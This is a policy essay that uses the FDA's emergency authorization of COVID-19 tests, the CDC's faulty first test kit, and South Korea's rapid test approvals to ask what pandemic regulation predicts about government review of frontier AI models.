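# What Pandemic Regulation Predicts About Government Oversight of Fast-Moving AI

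## How emergency authorization works, and what government capacity means

Emergency authorization lets people use a medical product before it has passed the ordinary government review. The best-known version is the American emergency use authorization (EUA), which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had the power to grant since 2004. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA granted more EUAs than for any earlier threat, some within days, covering tests, masks, ventilators, drugs and vaccines. Governments now face a comparable choice about whether to examine frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, before companies release them, and how long to make the companies wait. How much does the record of 2020 and 2021 predict about how governments will make that choice?

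People tend to draw one of two lessons from the record. One is that regulators are too slow for anything that moves fast. Rinehart's *Improving the FDA* (2023), a policy paper from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, cites an estimate that giving Americans access to rapid home tests from June 2020 through the end of that year would have averted 117,000 deaths and added $395 billion to GDP. The other lesson is that products nobody reviews turn out badly. In spring 2020 the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which detect signs of past infection in the blood, before it had reviewed them. Problematic tests reached the market as a result, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), an evaluation by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office of Inspector General. People can hold both views. The book chapter *Innovation Law and COVID-19*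 (2023) blames the FDA's evidence requirements for slowing the first diagnostic tests and, in the same passage, faults the agency for being too permissive with antibody tests.

Both lessons already appear in arguments about AI. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that future models should reach the public once developers have proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026). *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds that any safety evaluation has to count the benefits it delays, such as faster diagnosis and better-defended hospitals. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) also thinks FDA-style approval is a poor way to govern fast-moving AI. But he finds it more predictable than the reviews that followed Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on frontier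 models, because the FDA at least has an established process and must tie its decisions to specific risks.

### Who does what

American law treats a diagnostic test as a medical device, so the FDA's device centre reviewed COVID-19 tests. It had one team each for molecular tests (which detect the virus's genetic material), antigen tests (which detect its proteins) and antibody tests.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, usually makes the first test for a new pathogen. A developer has to show that its test works on real samples, and the CDC is often the first American body to have any. In 2020 this arrangement left the country with a single authorized test for most of February, and that test did not work in many of the laboratories that received it. Another federal agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, certifies clinical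 laboratories. *Innovation Law and COVID-19* points out that many academic laboratories were capable of running coronavirus tests but could not legally do so because they lacked this certificate.

All three agencies belong to HHS, which the health secretary heads. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, the FDA cannot grant an EUA until the secretary declares that circumstances justify it. The declaration must rest on one of four grounds: a domestic emergency involving a heightened risk of attack, a military emergency, a public health emergency, or an identified material threat to national security or health. A "significant potential" for any of the three emergencies is enough, so the secretary can act before an outbreak reaches the country.

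Each declaration covers a class of products. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page lists four for COVID-19, all from 2020: tests on February 4, respirators on March 2, other medical devices on March 24, and drugs and biological products (the class that includes vaccines) on March 27. These declarations are separate from the public health emergency, which the secretary declared on January 31, 2020 under a different statute. The EUAs remained in effect after that emergency expired in May 2023. The declarations for tests and other devices end on December 26, 2026, according to the FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19*. The declaration for drugs and biological products lasts until June 29, 2027, according to a notice on the Rural Health Information Hub's page *Termination of Declaration Authorizing Emergency Use of Drug and Biological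 Products* (2026).

### The four criteria and the evidence behind them

Once a declaration is in force, the FDA may authorize a product if it concludes that the product meets four criteria:

1. The virus or other agent named in the declaration can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
2. The evidence so far, taken as a whole, makes it reasonable to believe that the product may be effective as a test, treatment or preventive for that disease.
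3. It is also reasonable to believe that the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
4. No adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

The fourth criterion, that there be no adequate, approved and available alternative, is less strict than it looks. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), the guidance in force when the pandemic began, treats an approved alternative as unavailable if there is too little of it to meet the need, and as inadequate if, for example, it comes only as a tablet and the patients cannot swallow tablets. An authorized product is still unapproved, so one EUA does not block another. By May 2022 the FDA had issued EUAs for more than 400 COVID-19 tests.

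The second criterion accounts for most of the difference from ordinary review. To sell a new device, a company ordinarily needs to show a "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective. For an EUA, the company needs to support a "reasonable belief" that the product may be effective. The gap is at least as wide for drugs, because ordinary approval typically relies on randomized trials, while under the emergency statute the FDA considers controlled trials "if available".

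Neither phrase sets a numerical threshold, so in practice FDA staff decide how much evidence is enough. On February 29, 2020, when patient samples were scarce, the agency told test developers they could use fewer. It also accepted more contrived samples, which are human specimens that a laboratory has spiked with viral material. Contrived samples are easier to get but less reliable. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that the FDA later granted 59 authorizations that relied on them. The FDA can also ask for more than the minimum, as it did for COVID-19 vaccines in the summer of 2020.

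The emergency procedure tightened the rules for laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and uses itself without selling them as kits. The FDA usually gave such tests less scrutiny than an EUA involves, so a declaration meant to speed up access added a step for the hospital and university laboratories that might have filled an early gap in testing.

An EUA requires manufacturers to keep records and report adverse events. Patients and clinicians must be told that the product is authorized for emergency use and what its known risks are. The FDA may also limit who distributes the product or require further data collection. It can revise or revoke the authorization when the product no longer meets the criteria or when doing so would protect public health. The statute commits all of these decisions to the agency's discretion, so American courts have very little room to review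 them.

### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can err through harmful delay, which keeps a good product from people during review, or false clearance, which lets a bad or dangerous product through. False clearance is much easier to see because its victims can blame the product, whereas someone who caught the virus from a neighbour who couldn't get a test will rarely know it. An agency held responsible mainly for visible errors will therefore lean towards delay.

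A simple formula puts both errors on one scale. If reviewers take t days,

expected loss = (b × t) + (p(t) × H)

where b is the benefit forgone per day, p(t) is the chance that a danger is still undetected after t days of review, and H is the harm the danger would do. The first term is the cost of delay and grows with every day. The second is the cost of false clearance and shrinks as reviewers learn more. It pays to go on reviewing for as long as one more day removes more expected harm than a day of use would bring in benefit, and no longer.

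That calculation changes when the harm the product fights grows exponentially, as in an epidemic that doubles at a regular interval, because each day of delay loses more benefit than the last. If the benefit lost starts at b per day and grows at a rate g, a delay of t days loses a total of b × (e^(gt) − 1) / g, rather than b × t.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a product would save 100 lives a day but has a 20% chance of hiding a flaw that would kill 20,000 people. Suppose also that each week of review halves the chance that the flaw is still undetected. The table gives the expected number of lives lost if the disease is steady and if it doubles every week.

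| Days of review | Expected loss, steady disease | Expected loss, disease doubling weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 7 | 2,700 | 3,010 |
| 14 | 2,400 | 4,030 |
| 28 | 3,050 | 15,400 |

The best review lasts about two weeks for the steady disease and about one week for the doubling one, where a two-week review is slightly worse than none. So those calling for a proper review and those calling for immediate release could both be right about the same product, a few weeks apart.

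The formula treats b as known, but a review is partly meant to find out whether the product works. If a drug does nothing, b is zero and waiting does no harm. The formula also assumes that learning stops at release, although a regulator that keeps collecting data can withdraw a product before the full harm H has happened. Pre-release tests may be unable to find some dangers, in which case p(t) stops falling however long the review lasts. The harm from a bad release can also compound before anyone notices it, which makes H larger and favors a longer review. Whether a fast-moving situation calls for a shorter review therefore depends on whether the fast-growing harm comes from waiting or from a bad release.

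### What an agency needs

The table assumes that the agency is equally capable in every row. If its reviewers could instead halve the remaining chance of a hidden flaw every three and a half days, a week's review of the product in the right-hand column would reduce the expected loss from 3,010 lives to about 2,010, with no extra delay. Arguments over whether regulators should be stricter or looser tend to treat the speed of learning as fixed, but it depends largely on regulatory capacity, which consists of staff, expertise, legal powers, information and independence.

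Staff is the simplest component of capacity and the first that an emergency strains. An agency may have enough reviewers for a normal year but far too few when many times the usual number of applications arrive at once. Surge capacity is the ability to handle such an increase. In 2020 the FDA decided to accept every request for a test EUA and received a record number. The inspector general's evaluators concluded that the agency needs contingency plans for the next surge.

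Expertise lets reviewers judge how little evidence is enough. The decision about contrived samples required this kind of judgment, and no rule could have settled it in advance.

An agency's legal powers determine what it can demand, forbid or undo. The EUA statute gives the FDA broad power to forbid and undo, but no power to make anyone produce or use a product. The FDA also cannot run or certify another agency's laboratories. The inspector general's evaluators noted that preventing a repeat of the early testing failure would require action beyond the FDA's authority.

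An agency may also lack information, even when it has ample powers. In early 2020 FDA officials dealt directly with test developers but had no regular contact with the laboratories that ran the tests, so they were slow to notice how little testing was going on. Ordinary drug regulation handles this problem well, because a company that wants a licence has to run the experiments and hand over the results. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the AI industry, regards getting companies to produce information as a main lesson of the FDA model for AI, where outsiders know little about how companies build and deploy their systems.

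Independence means that officials can reach an unwelcome conclusion and act on it. The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for COVID-19 after President Trump repeatedly praised it, and revoked the authorization less than three months later. Londoño expects similar trouble with AI, arguing that giving the government power to clear models would invite officials to punish companies that are out of political favour.

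An agency's strength in one of these does not necessarily make up for its weakness in another. For example, more reviewers would not have told the FDA that public health laboratories were struggling.

### When a past case predicts anything

The FDA's slowness predicts a slow AI regulator only if whatever caused it is also present in AI regulation. If the FDA reacted late because it lacked contact with laboratories, the case helps predict how quickly an AI evaluator that hears only from developers would react, but is of little help with one that also monitors how people use the models.

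The two cases also need to involve similar losses from delay and from mistakes. A finding about how long to spend on a test during an epidemic applies to other situations in which each day of delay does more harm than the last. It may be misleading where the benefits of release are steady and a mistake is hard to reverse. The product also has to stay the same after review, or the reviewers' results no longer apply.

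The comparison also needs cases that went well, preferably under the same statute and in the same year. Failures alone cannot show which feature mattered, because the successes may have had it too. The comparison should also yield a prediction that could turn out false, such as "an agency without X will make error Y under pressure Z". Even a comparison that meets these requirements faces a serious objection. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell examine approval regulation, their term for a regime that requires a minimum of experiments and makes a government licence depend on them. They conclude that a simple application of it would suit frontier AI badly in several respects. Their doubt concerns the regime as a whole, so a narrower claim about what happens to an agency with too few people or poor information could survive it.

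Three public bodies are the obvious places to test such claims. In the United States, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISSI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, Fortune reported. The centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and then CAISI until 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.

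## The first American coronavirus test, January to March 2020

The CDC's faulty test was the only authorized coronavirus test in the United States for 25 days in February 2020. The FDA reviewed the test in a day, and most of the delay came from how the CDC made its kits, the lack of a second test, how little the FDA knew about the laboratories, and a rule that stopped hospitals and universities from using their own tests.

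### How the test works

The CDC's test uses the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough of it to detect. A laboratory first converts the virus's RNA into DNA. It then adds primers, short pieces of DNA that attach to either end of the chosen stretch, and an enzyme that copies the DNA between them. Each round of heating and cooling can double the number of copies, so 40 rounds could turn one molecule into about a trillion. Another short piece of DNA, the probe, attaches between the primers. It carries a dye and a quencher that blocks the dye's light. As the enzyme copies the stretch, it cuts the probe, which separates the dye from the quencher and makes the sample glow. If the glow passes a set level within 40 rounds, the laboratory counts the stretch as present.

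The CDC's kit tested for three stretches, called N1, N2 and N3, of one viral gene. N1 and N2 were specific to the new virus. N3 also occurs in other SARS-like coronaviruses, and the designers included it so that the test would still work if the virus mutated elsewhere in the gene. A patient counted as positive only if the test detected all three. If it detected only one or two, the laboratory had to repeat the test and contact the CDC if the result was the same.

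The method is very sensitive. The CDC's paper on the test's design, *US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel*, gives a detection limit of five copies of the target per reaction. This sensitivity also means that a few stray copies in the kit's chemicals can make an uninfected sample look infected. Laboratories guard against this with controls. The positive control contains the target and must glow, while the negative control contains only water and must not. Every laboratory had to run these checks before using the kit on patients.

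### January 9 to February 29

FDA and CDC officials began discussing a test on January 9. Chinese health officials posted the virus's genome the next day, and within a week the CDC had a test for use in its own laboratories, according to *Initial Public Health Response and Interim Clinical Guidance*, a CDC report. That test worked, but the kits the CDC made for public health laboratories had problems. State and local governments run these laboratories, which were supposed to handle testing until companies could supply tests in bulk.

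Three CDC laboratories worked on the test. The Respiratory Virus Diagnostic laboratory designed it and checked its quality, a core laboratory synthesized the primers and probes, and a third laboratory dried and packed them. The HHS Office of the General Counsel's *Summary of the Findings* (2020) dates each step. The core laboratory made the primers and probes for the kits between about January 23 and 27 and passed them to the respiratory laboratory on January 28. The third laboratory dried them on January 29 and assembled the kits on February 1. Its staff then learned that the kits would ship the next day, before anyone had done the final quality checks.

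The CDC completed its application on February 3, and the FDA authorized the test the next day. The CDC sent kits to 115 laboratories, including public health and military ones. The table lists the main events that followed, drawn mostly from the 2022 evaluation by the HHS Office of Inspector General.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 8 | Public health laboratories start reporting that their negative controls glow |
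| February 10 | The CDC tells the FDA that 10 public health laboratories have problems with N3 |
| February 12 | The number reaches 26 |
| February 15 | The CDC reports problems with N1 as well, which it later puts at six laboratories |
| February 21 | The FDA learns that only seven public health laboratories are using the test |
| February 24 | The Association of Public Health Laboratories asks the FDA to let some members use their own tests |
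| February 26 | The FDA lets laboratories leave out N3 if it is the only faulty component |
| February 29 | The FDA authorizes New York State's test and lets qualified laboratories start testing before it reviews their tests |

Forty-seven days passed between the publication of the genome and the decision to drop N3. The CDC took 24 of them to complete its application, the FDA took one to review it, and most laboratories then waited another 22 for a kit they could use. The FDA's review was slightly less quick than the one-day figure suggests, since its staff had been talking to the CDC for almost four weeks by then.

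A slower review would probably not have caught the problem. The FDA judges a test on data from its developer, and the CDC's early validation used reagents (the primers and probes) that it had made before the first lot of kits. The important fault was in the finished kits, and when CDC scientists later retested some of the early material, its N1 reagents gave no false positives.

### Contamination and a flaw in the design

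On February 21 the FDA also learned that the CDC had not yet found the cause, and it sent Timothy Stenzel, the head of its diagnostics office, to Atlanta. The HHS lawyers later interviewed him, and BuzzFeed News obtained their notes, which record impressions rather than exact words. According to the notes, guards turned Stenzel away that Saturday because the campus was closed. Once inside, he thought the core and packing laboratories looked very clean but the respiratory laboratory messy. Its staff had handled virus samples and positive controls in the main room, and people walked from there into the smaller rooms where others handled the reagents.

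Stenzel concluded that the test's design was sound and that contamination during manufacturing had spoiled the kits. A design flaw would have required the CDC to get authorization for a new test, whereas contamination allowed it to keep replacing the bad kits. Three CDC employees who spoke to BuzzFeed News disputed his description of the laboratory. But the HHS lawyers mostly agreed with him. They reported in June 2020 that the respiratory laboratory had probably contaminated one reagent, because negative controls began to fail only after the material had passed through that laboratory.

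Eighteen months later, CDC scientists published a different answer in *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus* (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021). They ran the test on plates in which most wells contained water and no virus, counted the wells that glowed, and then sequenced the DNA in those wells. They compared kits from the first lot with the CDC's early validation material and with N3 reagents from a commercial vendor.

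| Reagents | False positives, N1 | False positives, N3 |
|---|---|---|
| CDC's early validation material | 0% | 0.5–2% |
| First lot of kits | 2% | 97% |
| Commercial vendor | not tested | 0.5–2% |

Contamination caused the N1 false positives. About a third of the DNA sequences from them matched the virus's N1 stretch except for four changed letters. The same four changes appeared in a synthetic template that the CDC had made at about the time it was producing the kits. Lee and colleagues think the template got into the reagents during quality checks in the respiratory laboratory.

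The team found no contaminating template in N3. One end of the N3 probe can pair with one end of an N3 primer. The enzyme then copies the joined pieces, which releases the dye even when no virus is present. Reagents from all three sources did this, so Lee and colleagues call it a design flaw. N3 was the component most laboratories complained about. On this evidence, Stenzel and the lawyers were right about the contamination but wrong about the fault that stopped most of the testing.

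I don't think the design flaw fully explains the failures. The design was the same in every row of the table, but only the CDC's kits failed almost every time. The team found more false positives in kits tested about 21 months after production began than in those tested at about one month, so laboratories may not have seen a 97% rate in February. The team suggests that storing the primers and probe in one tube, together with freezing and thawing, made the problem worse, but says it does not know which factors drive the rate. BuzzFeed News also notes that large companies kept using N3 in authorized tests for the rest of the pandemic.

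There is a separate dispute over which laboratory let the contamination in. A CDC official argued in an email that the template's genetic signature pointed to the core laboratory, which had made the early templates. But the respiratory laboratory had the template too, so the four changed letters identify the template but don't show which laboratory it escaped from.

### Why the CDC did not catch it

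NPR's *CDC Report*, which drew on an unreleased internal review, reported that the CDC's final quality check on February 6 had suggested the kits could fail 33% of the time. Kits began reaching laboratories that day, and the CDC neither recalled them nor sent an alert. It had used the wrong procedure for an earlier round of checks. It had also never set a failure rate at which a kit should be held back, so the decision fell to the head of the laboratory that had made the test.

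*CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, gives the fullest account of how the failure could happen. The auditors interviewed staff, read emails and procedures from January to March 2020, and compared what they found with federal internal control standards. They did not judge the CDC's scientific decisions, and say only that the weaknesses "may have contributed" to the failure.

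The respiratory laboratory was a research group with two or three scientists and an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000. It had no written procedures for making a test kit, so its lead scientist adapted the CDC influenza laboratory's procedures and wrote the rest during the work. On January 15 the scientist told managers that the job needed about 20 more people with experience in areas such as manufacturing and quality control. About 13 came, some part-time. The lead scientist ended up managing and working on every stage, and then looking for the fault.

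Space was also short. The core laboratory normally avoided making reagents and viral material at the same time, because one could contaminate the other. Outside manufacturers could not supply the viral material for at least two weeks, so the respiratory laboratory pressed the core laboratory to make both. It agreed and made them on separate machines in separate rooms. BuzzFeed News reported that the CDC had made the same choice in 2012 with its test for MERS, another coronavirus disease, and had contaminated that test too.

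CDC staff kept documents in two computer systems that did not work together, and the auditors counted about four versions of the quality-control procedure. The CDC used one on its small trial lot, put another in its FDA application, gave a third to its own compliance office, and sent a fourth to the public health laboratories. Some staff could not tell drafts from current documents.

No senior official was in a position to notice the problems with the test. The center that first ran the response had no record of approving the test plan, and its leaders told the auditors that they had trusted the scientists because most of the leaders were not scientists. After the whole agency took over on January 21, its laboratory task force passed progress reports upwards but did not oversee the science. Staff described daily pressure from above, mostly about when the test would be ready.

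Before finalizing its next coronavirus test, which also detects influenza, the CDC had experts from outside the design team evaluate the work and tried the test in three public health laboratories. Even a small trial like this might have exposed the problem with N3 in February, but the problem with N1 would have been harder to spot. If 2% of negative controls give a false positive, a laboratory that runs ten of them will see no false positives about four times in five.

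### No second test

The bad batch of kits might not have delayed testing by three weeks if laboratories had had another test to use. The FDA knew in January and February that many private developers were interested in making tests, but none had an authorization. The inspector general's evaluators found that the federal government had no backup plan in case the CDC's test failed.

A working design already existed abroad. The World Health Organization published a German test protocol on January 16, and South Korean companies were designing tests too. Auditors at the HHS Office of Inspector General attribute the CDC's decision to make its own test partly to timing, since the German and CDC tests were developed at the same time, and partly to American approval rules. One of the CDC test's designers told the HHS lawyers that the agency's scientists expected to make a better one, as they believed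 they had with MERS. A CDC employee told BuzzFeed News that using a German test would also have been politically impossible. The CDC could still have validated another test as a backup, but according to BuzzFeed News it never did.

Companies also had reasons to hold back. Large manufacturers had been left with unsold tests after the Ebola and Zika outbreaks, and many experts expected the new coronavirus to stay limited, as SARS and MERS had.

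Supply grew quickly once the agencies brought in outside manufacturers. The FDA suggested that the CDC add two contractors to its authorization, and together they released more than a million tests in the first week of March, more than five million in the second and more than ten million in the third. The FDA also encouraged the CDC to let other developers rely on its design and data, and New York State used that route to get its authorization on February 29. None of this needed a new law or invention, so the agencies could have arranged much of it in January.

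### What the FDA could not see

The FDA dealt with test developers rather than laboratories, and the CDC had developed this test. Nearly everything the FDA knew about the laboratories therefore came from the CDC, whose test was failing.

The FDA heard about the faults quickly, but it did not know how many laboratories had got the test running. On February 12 it knew that 26 of the 115 laboratories that had received kits were having problems, and FDA officials believed that dozens of others were testing. In fact, many laboratories had not tried the kit yet. According to notes from the HHS lawyers' interview with the head of the respiratory laboratory, N3 failed in 36 of the 48 that had.

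The FDA learned from press reports that far fewer laboratories were testing than it had expected. When it asked the CDC on February 21, the CDC replied that seven were testing and that those seven, together with its own laboratories in Atlanta, were meeting the country's needs. The FDA began to change course only after the letter from the Association of Public Health Laboratories on February 24, when it also started joining the CDC's regular calls with the association. It also learned that many laboratories had not known they could apply for their own EUAs.

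### Tests that needed permission

The FDA has usually chosen not to enforce its requirements for laboratory-developed tests, a policy called enforcement discretion, so most of these tests reach patients without FDA review. The agency did not extend this leniency to tests for a disease covered by an emergency declaration. According to *Early Development and Regulation of Diagnostic Testing for COVID-19* (Sarata, 2021), the FDA's reason was that a false negative for an infectious disease endangers other people as well as the patient.

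The February 4 declaration that allowed the CDC's test onto the market also barred other laboratories from using their own tests until the FDA authorized them. The American Association for Clinical Chemistry complained in a published letter to the FDA's commissioner that the rule was thwarting laboratories' ability to test at a crucial time. BuzzFeed News reported that the paperwork discouraged smaller laboratories. They also struggled to find patient samples to show that their tests worked. In the inspector general's survey, 173 of the 226 test developers who had tried to get validation material said getting it was at least somewhat challenging.

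Some laboratories were ready early. A team at the University of Washington began work on a test in early January. Geoffrey Baird, a laboratory medicine expert there, told BuzzFeed News that his laboratory had a test ready the week after the genome came out and should have been allowed to use it that month. The declaration was not made until February 4, so it cannot by itself explain the delay in January, but it helps explain the delay in the weeks that followed.

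In the same city, Helen Chu's team at the Seattle Flu Study had been collecting samples from people with respiratory illnesses since 2018. On February 25 the team started testing them for the coronavirus without government approval, according to a New York Times article carried by the Las Vegas Sun. A local teenager who had not travelled recently soon tested positive, which meant the virus was spreading in the area. Officials had objected that participants had not given explicit permission for this use of their samples. The study was also cleared to use its results for research but not for diagnosis, GeekWire reported. These were real objections, particularly the one about consent, but neither was evidence that the test was inaccurate.

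An FDA official defended the EUA requirement to BuzzFeed News, saying that without it, a flood of bad tests would have reached doctors in February. That might have happened, but the rule was the FDA's own policy, and the agency relaxed it for qualified laboratories five days after the association's letter, with no change in the law. It could have done the same on February 4 and still limited the exemption to laboratories certified for complex work.

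In August 2020 HHS went much further, announcing that the FDA could not require review of any laboratory-developed test without a formal rulemaking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HHS Announcement on FDA Premarket Review of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)* (2020). Laboratories could still apply voluntarily. They had some reason to, since unauthorized tests did not qualify for certain protections against lawsuits. In October the FDA said it would temporarily stop reviewing those applications, but HHS ordered it to continue. *Proposal for a national diagnostics action plan for the United States* (2023) recommends an emergency process that does not restrict laboratory-developed tests at all.

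### What 25 days cost

If infections double every T days, a 25-day delay multiplies them by 2^(25/T). The Seattle Flu Study's samples allow a rough estimate of T. The CDC's *Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States* reports that 8 of 1,255 samples from the week beginning February 21 were positive, and 29 of 1,862 from the week after. The positive share grew by a factor of 2.4 in seven days, which implies a doubling time of about 5.4 days. This estimate is very uncertain because the first week had only eight positives. A simple 95% interval runs from about 2.9 days to more than 40.

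| Doubling time | Growth in infections over 25 days |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 320-fold |
| 4 days | 76-fold |
| 5.4 days | 24-fold |
| 7 days | 12-fold |

These figures measure how much an epidemic grows in 25 days, not how many infections the missing tests caused. Testing reduces infections only if infected people then isolate and their contacts stay at home. If earlier testing had slowed growth by a fifth over the 25 days, which is my assumption, there would have been about a third as many infections at the end with a three-day doubling time, and about half as many with a 5.4-day one. Those are large reductions, but nowhere near 320-fold.

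The number of cases that testing could have found also depends on the week. None of the 5,270 Seattle samples collected from January 1 to February 20 was positive. When none of n samples is positive, the true share of positives is probably below 3/n, or fewer than one in 1,750 on average here. GeekWire reported that comparisons of viral genomes suggested the virus had already been spreading undetected for about six weeks, with hundreds of people probably infected in the Seattle area. These findings are compatible, since a few hundred infections in a region of several million people would hardly show up in a sample of that size. In early February, broad testing would have needed thousands of samples to find one local case.

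By the last week of February, at the rate in the Seattle samples, testing 200 people with respiratory symptoms would have had about a 70% chance of finding at least one infection. A single CDC kit held enough material to test about 800 people. Much of the harm from the delay in Seattle probably came from the eight days after February 21, when the FDA learned that most laboratories were not testing.

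But a working kit would have found those cases only if laboratories had been allowed to test the right people. The CDC's guidance focused on patients who had travelled to an affected area or had contact with a known case, and on people in hospital with severe unexplained illness. *Rapid Sentinel Surveillance for COVID-19* (Zwald, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports that this guidance was still in force when Santa Clara County, California, found its first case of probable community spread on February 27. The teenager in Seattle would probably not have qualified. The criteria were narrow partly because tests were scarce, so the faulty kits also caused some of this harm.

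Swabs ran short as well as kits, and by March so did other testing supplies, to the point that the FDA told developers they could substitute materials without asking. More than a million CDC-designed tests went out in the first week of March, yet American laboratories ran only about 2,000 tests on March 6, the day President Trump said that anybody who wanted a test could get one. Some of that gap was due to the time needed to ship and verify the new kits. If the original kits had worked, laboratories would probably have run into the other shortages a few weeks earlier, when far fewer people were infected.

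## South Korea's emergency test approvals

South Korea authorized its first coronavirus test on February 4, 2020, the same day the FDA authorized the CDC's faulty kit. The Korean kit worked, and within three days 47 medical institutions were testing patients with it. South Korea and the United States had found their first cases on the same day in January, but by mid-March South Korea had run about 30 times as many tests per person.

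Private laboratories in South Korea could use only government-authorized kits, and the government authorized very few of the kits that companies submitted, so leniency does not explain the gap.

### What changed after MERS

In May 2015 a businessman returned to South Korea from the Middle East with MERS and visited three hospitals, none of which suspected it. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38, according to a Reuters investigation of coronavirus testing published in The Japan Times (2020).

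South Korea could not test for MERS fast enough. The Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC) ran every test itself until May 30, when 17 local government laboratories began testing too. Five commercial laboratories followed on June 3 and 40 hospitals on June 6. None of them had an approved kit, so they used products sold for research, and officials lost time working out which were accurate enough for patients. This account comes from Park, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*. All three work for the agency, which has an interest in showing that it learned from the episode.

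Medical experts called for an American-style emergency authorization, and South Korea adopted one for diagnostic tests. Kim (2022) explains in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* that the head of the KCDC asks the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety to exempt a test kit from the ordinary examination, and the ministry grants the exemption. The rules are part of the medical device regulations, so they cannot cover drugs or vaccines. Officials first used them in August 2016, for MERS and Zika tests.

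The KCDC also set up a standing consultative body with outside experts. Its main partner was the Korean Society for Laboratory Medicine, whose members run hospital and university laboratories. The government paid for research that companies could use. Its budget for infectious diseases rose from $58 million to $135 million in 2016, and about half went to research and development, according to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* (Lee, 2020).

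MERS also changed how officials traced contacts. Five patients caused 153 of the 186 infections, Kim reports, so finding one infectious person early could prevent dozens of cases. The National Assembly added a provision on disclosing information to the public during an epidemic. According to The Week's *South Korea's coronavirus success*, officials in 2020 could follow an infected person's movements over the previous 14 days through phone companies, which hold each customer's national ID number. This tracking seriously intruded on privacy, and much of the value of Korean testing depended on it.

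### January to March 2020

After the second Korean case, on January 24, the KCDC gave its own test to the local government laboratories, which could then test up to 2,000 people a day. On January 27, during the Lunar New Year holiday, officials called more than 20 companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station. They told the companies, when the country had only four known cases, to develop test kits quickly and promised swift authorization. The KCDC invited applications the next day and published its test method the day after that.

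| 2020 | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| January 27–29 | Officials meet companies, invite applications and publish a test method | The CDC finishes making reagents for its kits |
| February 4 | The drug ministry authorizes Kogene Biotech's kit | The FDA authorizes the CDC's kit |
| February 7–8 | 47 medical institutions start testing | Public health laboratories start reporting faults |
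| February 12 | The ministry authorizes a second kit, from Seegene | 26 laboratories have problems with the CDC's kit |
| February 20–21 | Officials start testing about 9,000 members of a church in Daegu | Seven public health laboratories are testing |
| February 27–29 | The ministry authorizes a third and a fourth kit | The FDA authorizes New York's test and lets qualified laboratories start before review |

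The ministry authorized a fifth kit on March 13. Laboratories had been running about 20,000 tests a day since March 1, according to *Nationwide External Quality Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Molecular Testing, South Korea* (Sung, Han and colleagues, 2020). Later that month, the laboratory society gave a figure of around 10,000. Even at the lower figure, South Korea was far ahead of the United States, where 31 public health laboratories could run the test on February 29, according to Fortune (2020).

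### How officials checked the kits

A company first sent its documents to the KCDC and the drug ministry. If its performance data were complete, the KCDC and the laboratory society compared the kit with the KCDC's own test. The KCDC requested authorization only for kits that performed at least as well. Kogene received authorization seven days after applying.

Reviewers can't have had many patient samples to work with that week. *Evaluation of Four Commercial Kits for SARS-CoV-2 Real-Time Reverse-Transcription Polymerase Chain Reaction* describes the first Korean kits as authorized "without clinical validation", while the ministry lists a clinical evaluation among its steps. The disagreement may be over how many patients a clinical validation needs. Officials knew that the early evidence was limited and planned further checks. Laboratories had to show that their results matched the government's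 on an initial pool of patient samples. Private laboratories also had to complete training and pass a proficiency test before they could test anyone.

From March 23 to 27 the KCDC required all 118 laboratories then testing for the virus to analyse the same set of prepared samples. Sung and colleagues report that 110, or 93.2%, got every scored sample right. The eight laboratories that made errors were among the 38 using Seegene's kit, and every error was on material from the lower airways, such as sputum. The organizers could not tell whether the kit was less sensitive or whether something in the samples interfered with it. They asked the eight laboratories to correct their procedures, and all the laboratories that took a follow-up test a month later passed.

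The 93.2% figure is slightly high because the organizers scored only samples that more than 80% of laboratories got right. This excluded the weakest sputum sample, which 25 laboratories got wrong. The organizers think the heat they had used to kill the virus may have exposed its RNA to damage. The government still learned from the exercise which authorized kit to worry about, within eight weeks of the first authorization.

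Experts from the KCDC and the laboratory society also advised laboratories on doubtful results. For example, their guide, *COVID-19 Molecular Testing in Korea*, notes that the manual for one authorized kit listed a single positive gene as a sign of infection, whereas the society's guidelines required all targeted genes to be positive.

South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety authorized only a small share of the test kits submitted. It had received 64 applications from 42 companies by March 9, according to the Inquirer's *Experience from MERS made Korea's COVID-19 test kits possible* (2020). Korea Biomedical Review reported that observers in March expected most applicants to succeed. But the ministry's *K-Quarantine Testing Reagents in the Post-Corona Era* (2020) counts six authorizations by May 22, with another ten kits in clinical evaluation. The ministry does not say how many of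 the other 48 applications it refused. Some companies may have withdrawn or still been waiting, so 48 is an upper limit on refusals at that date.

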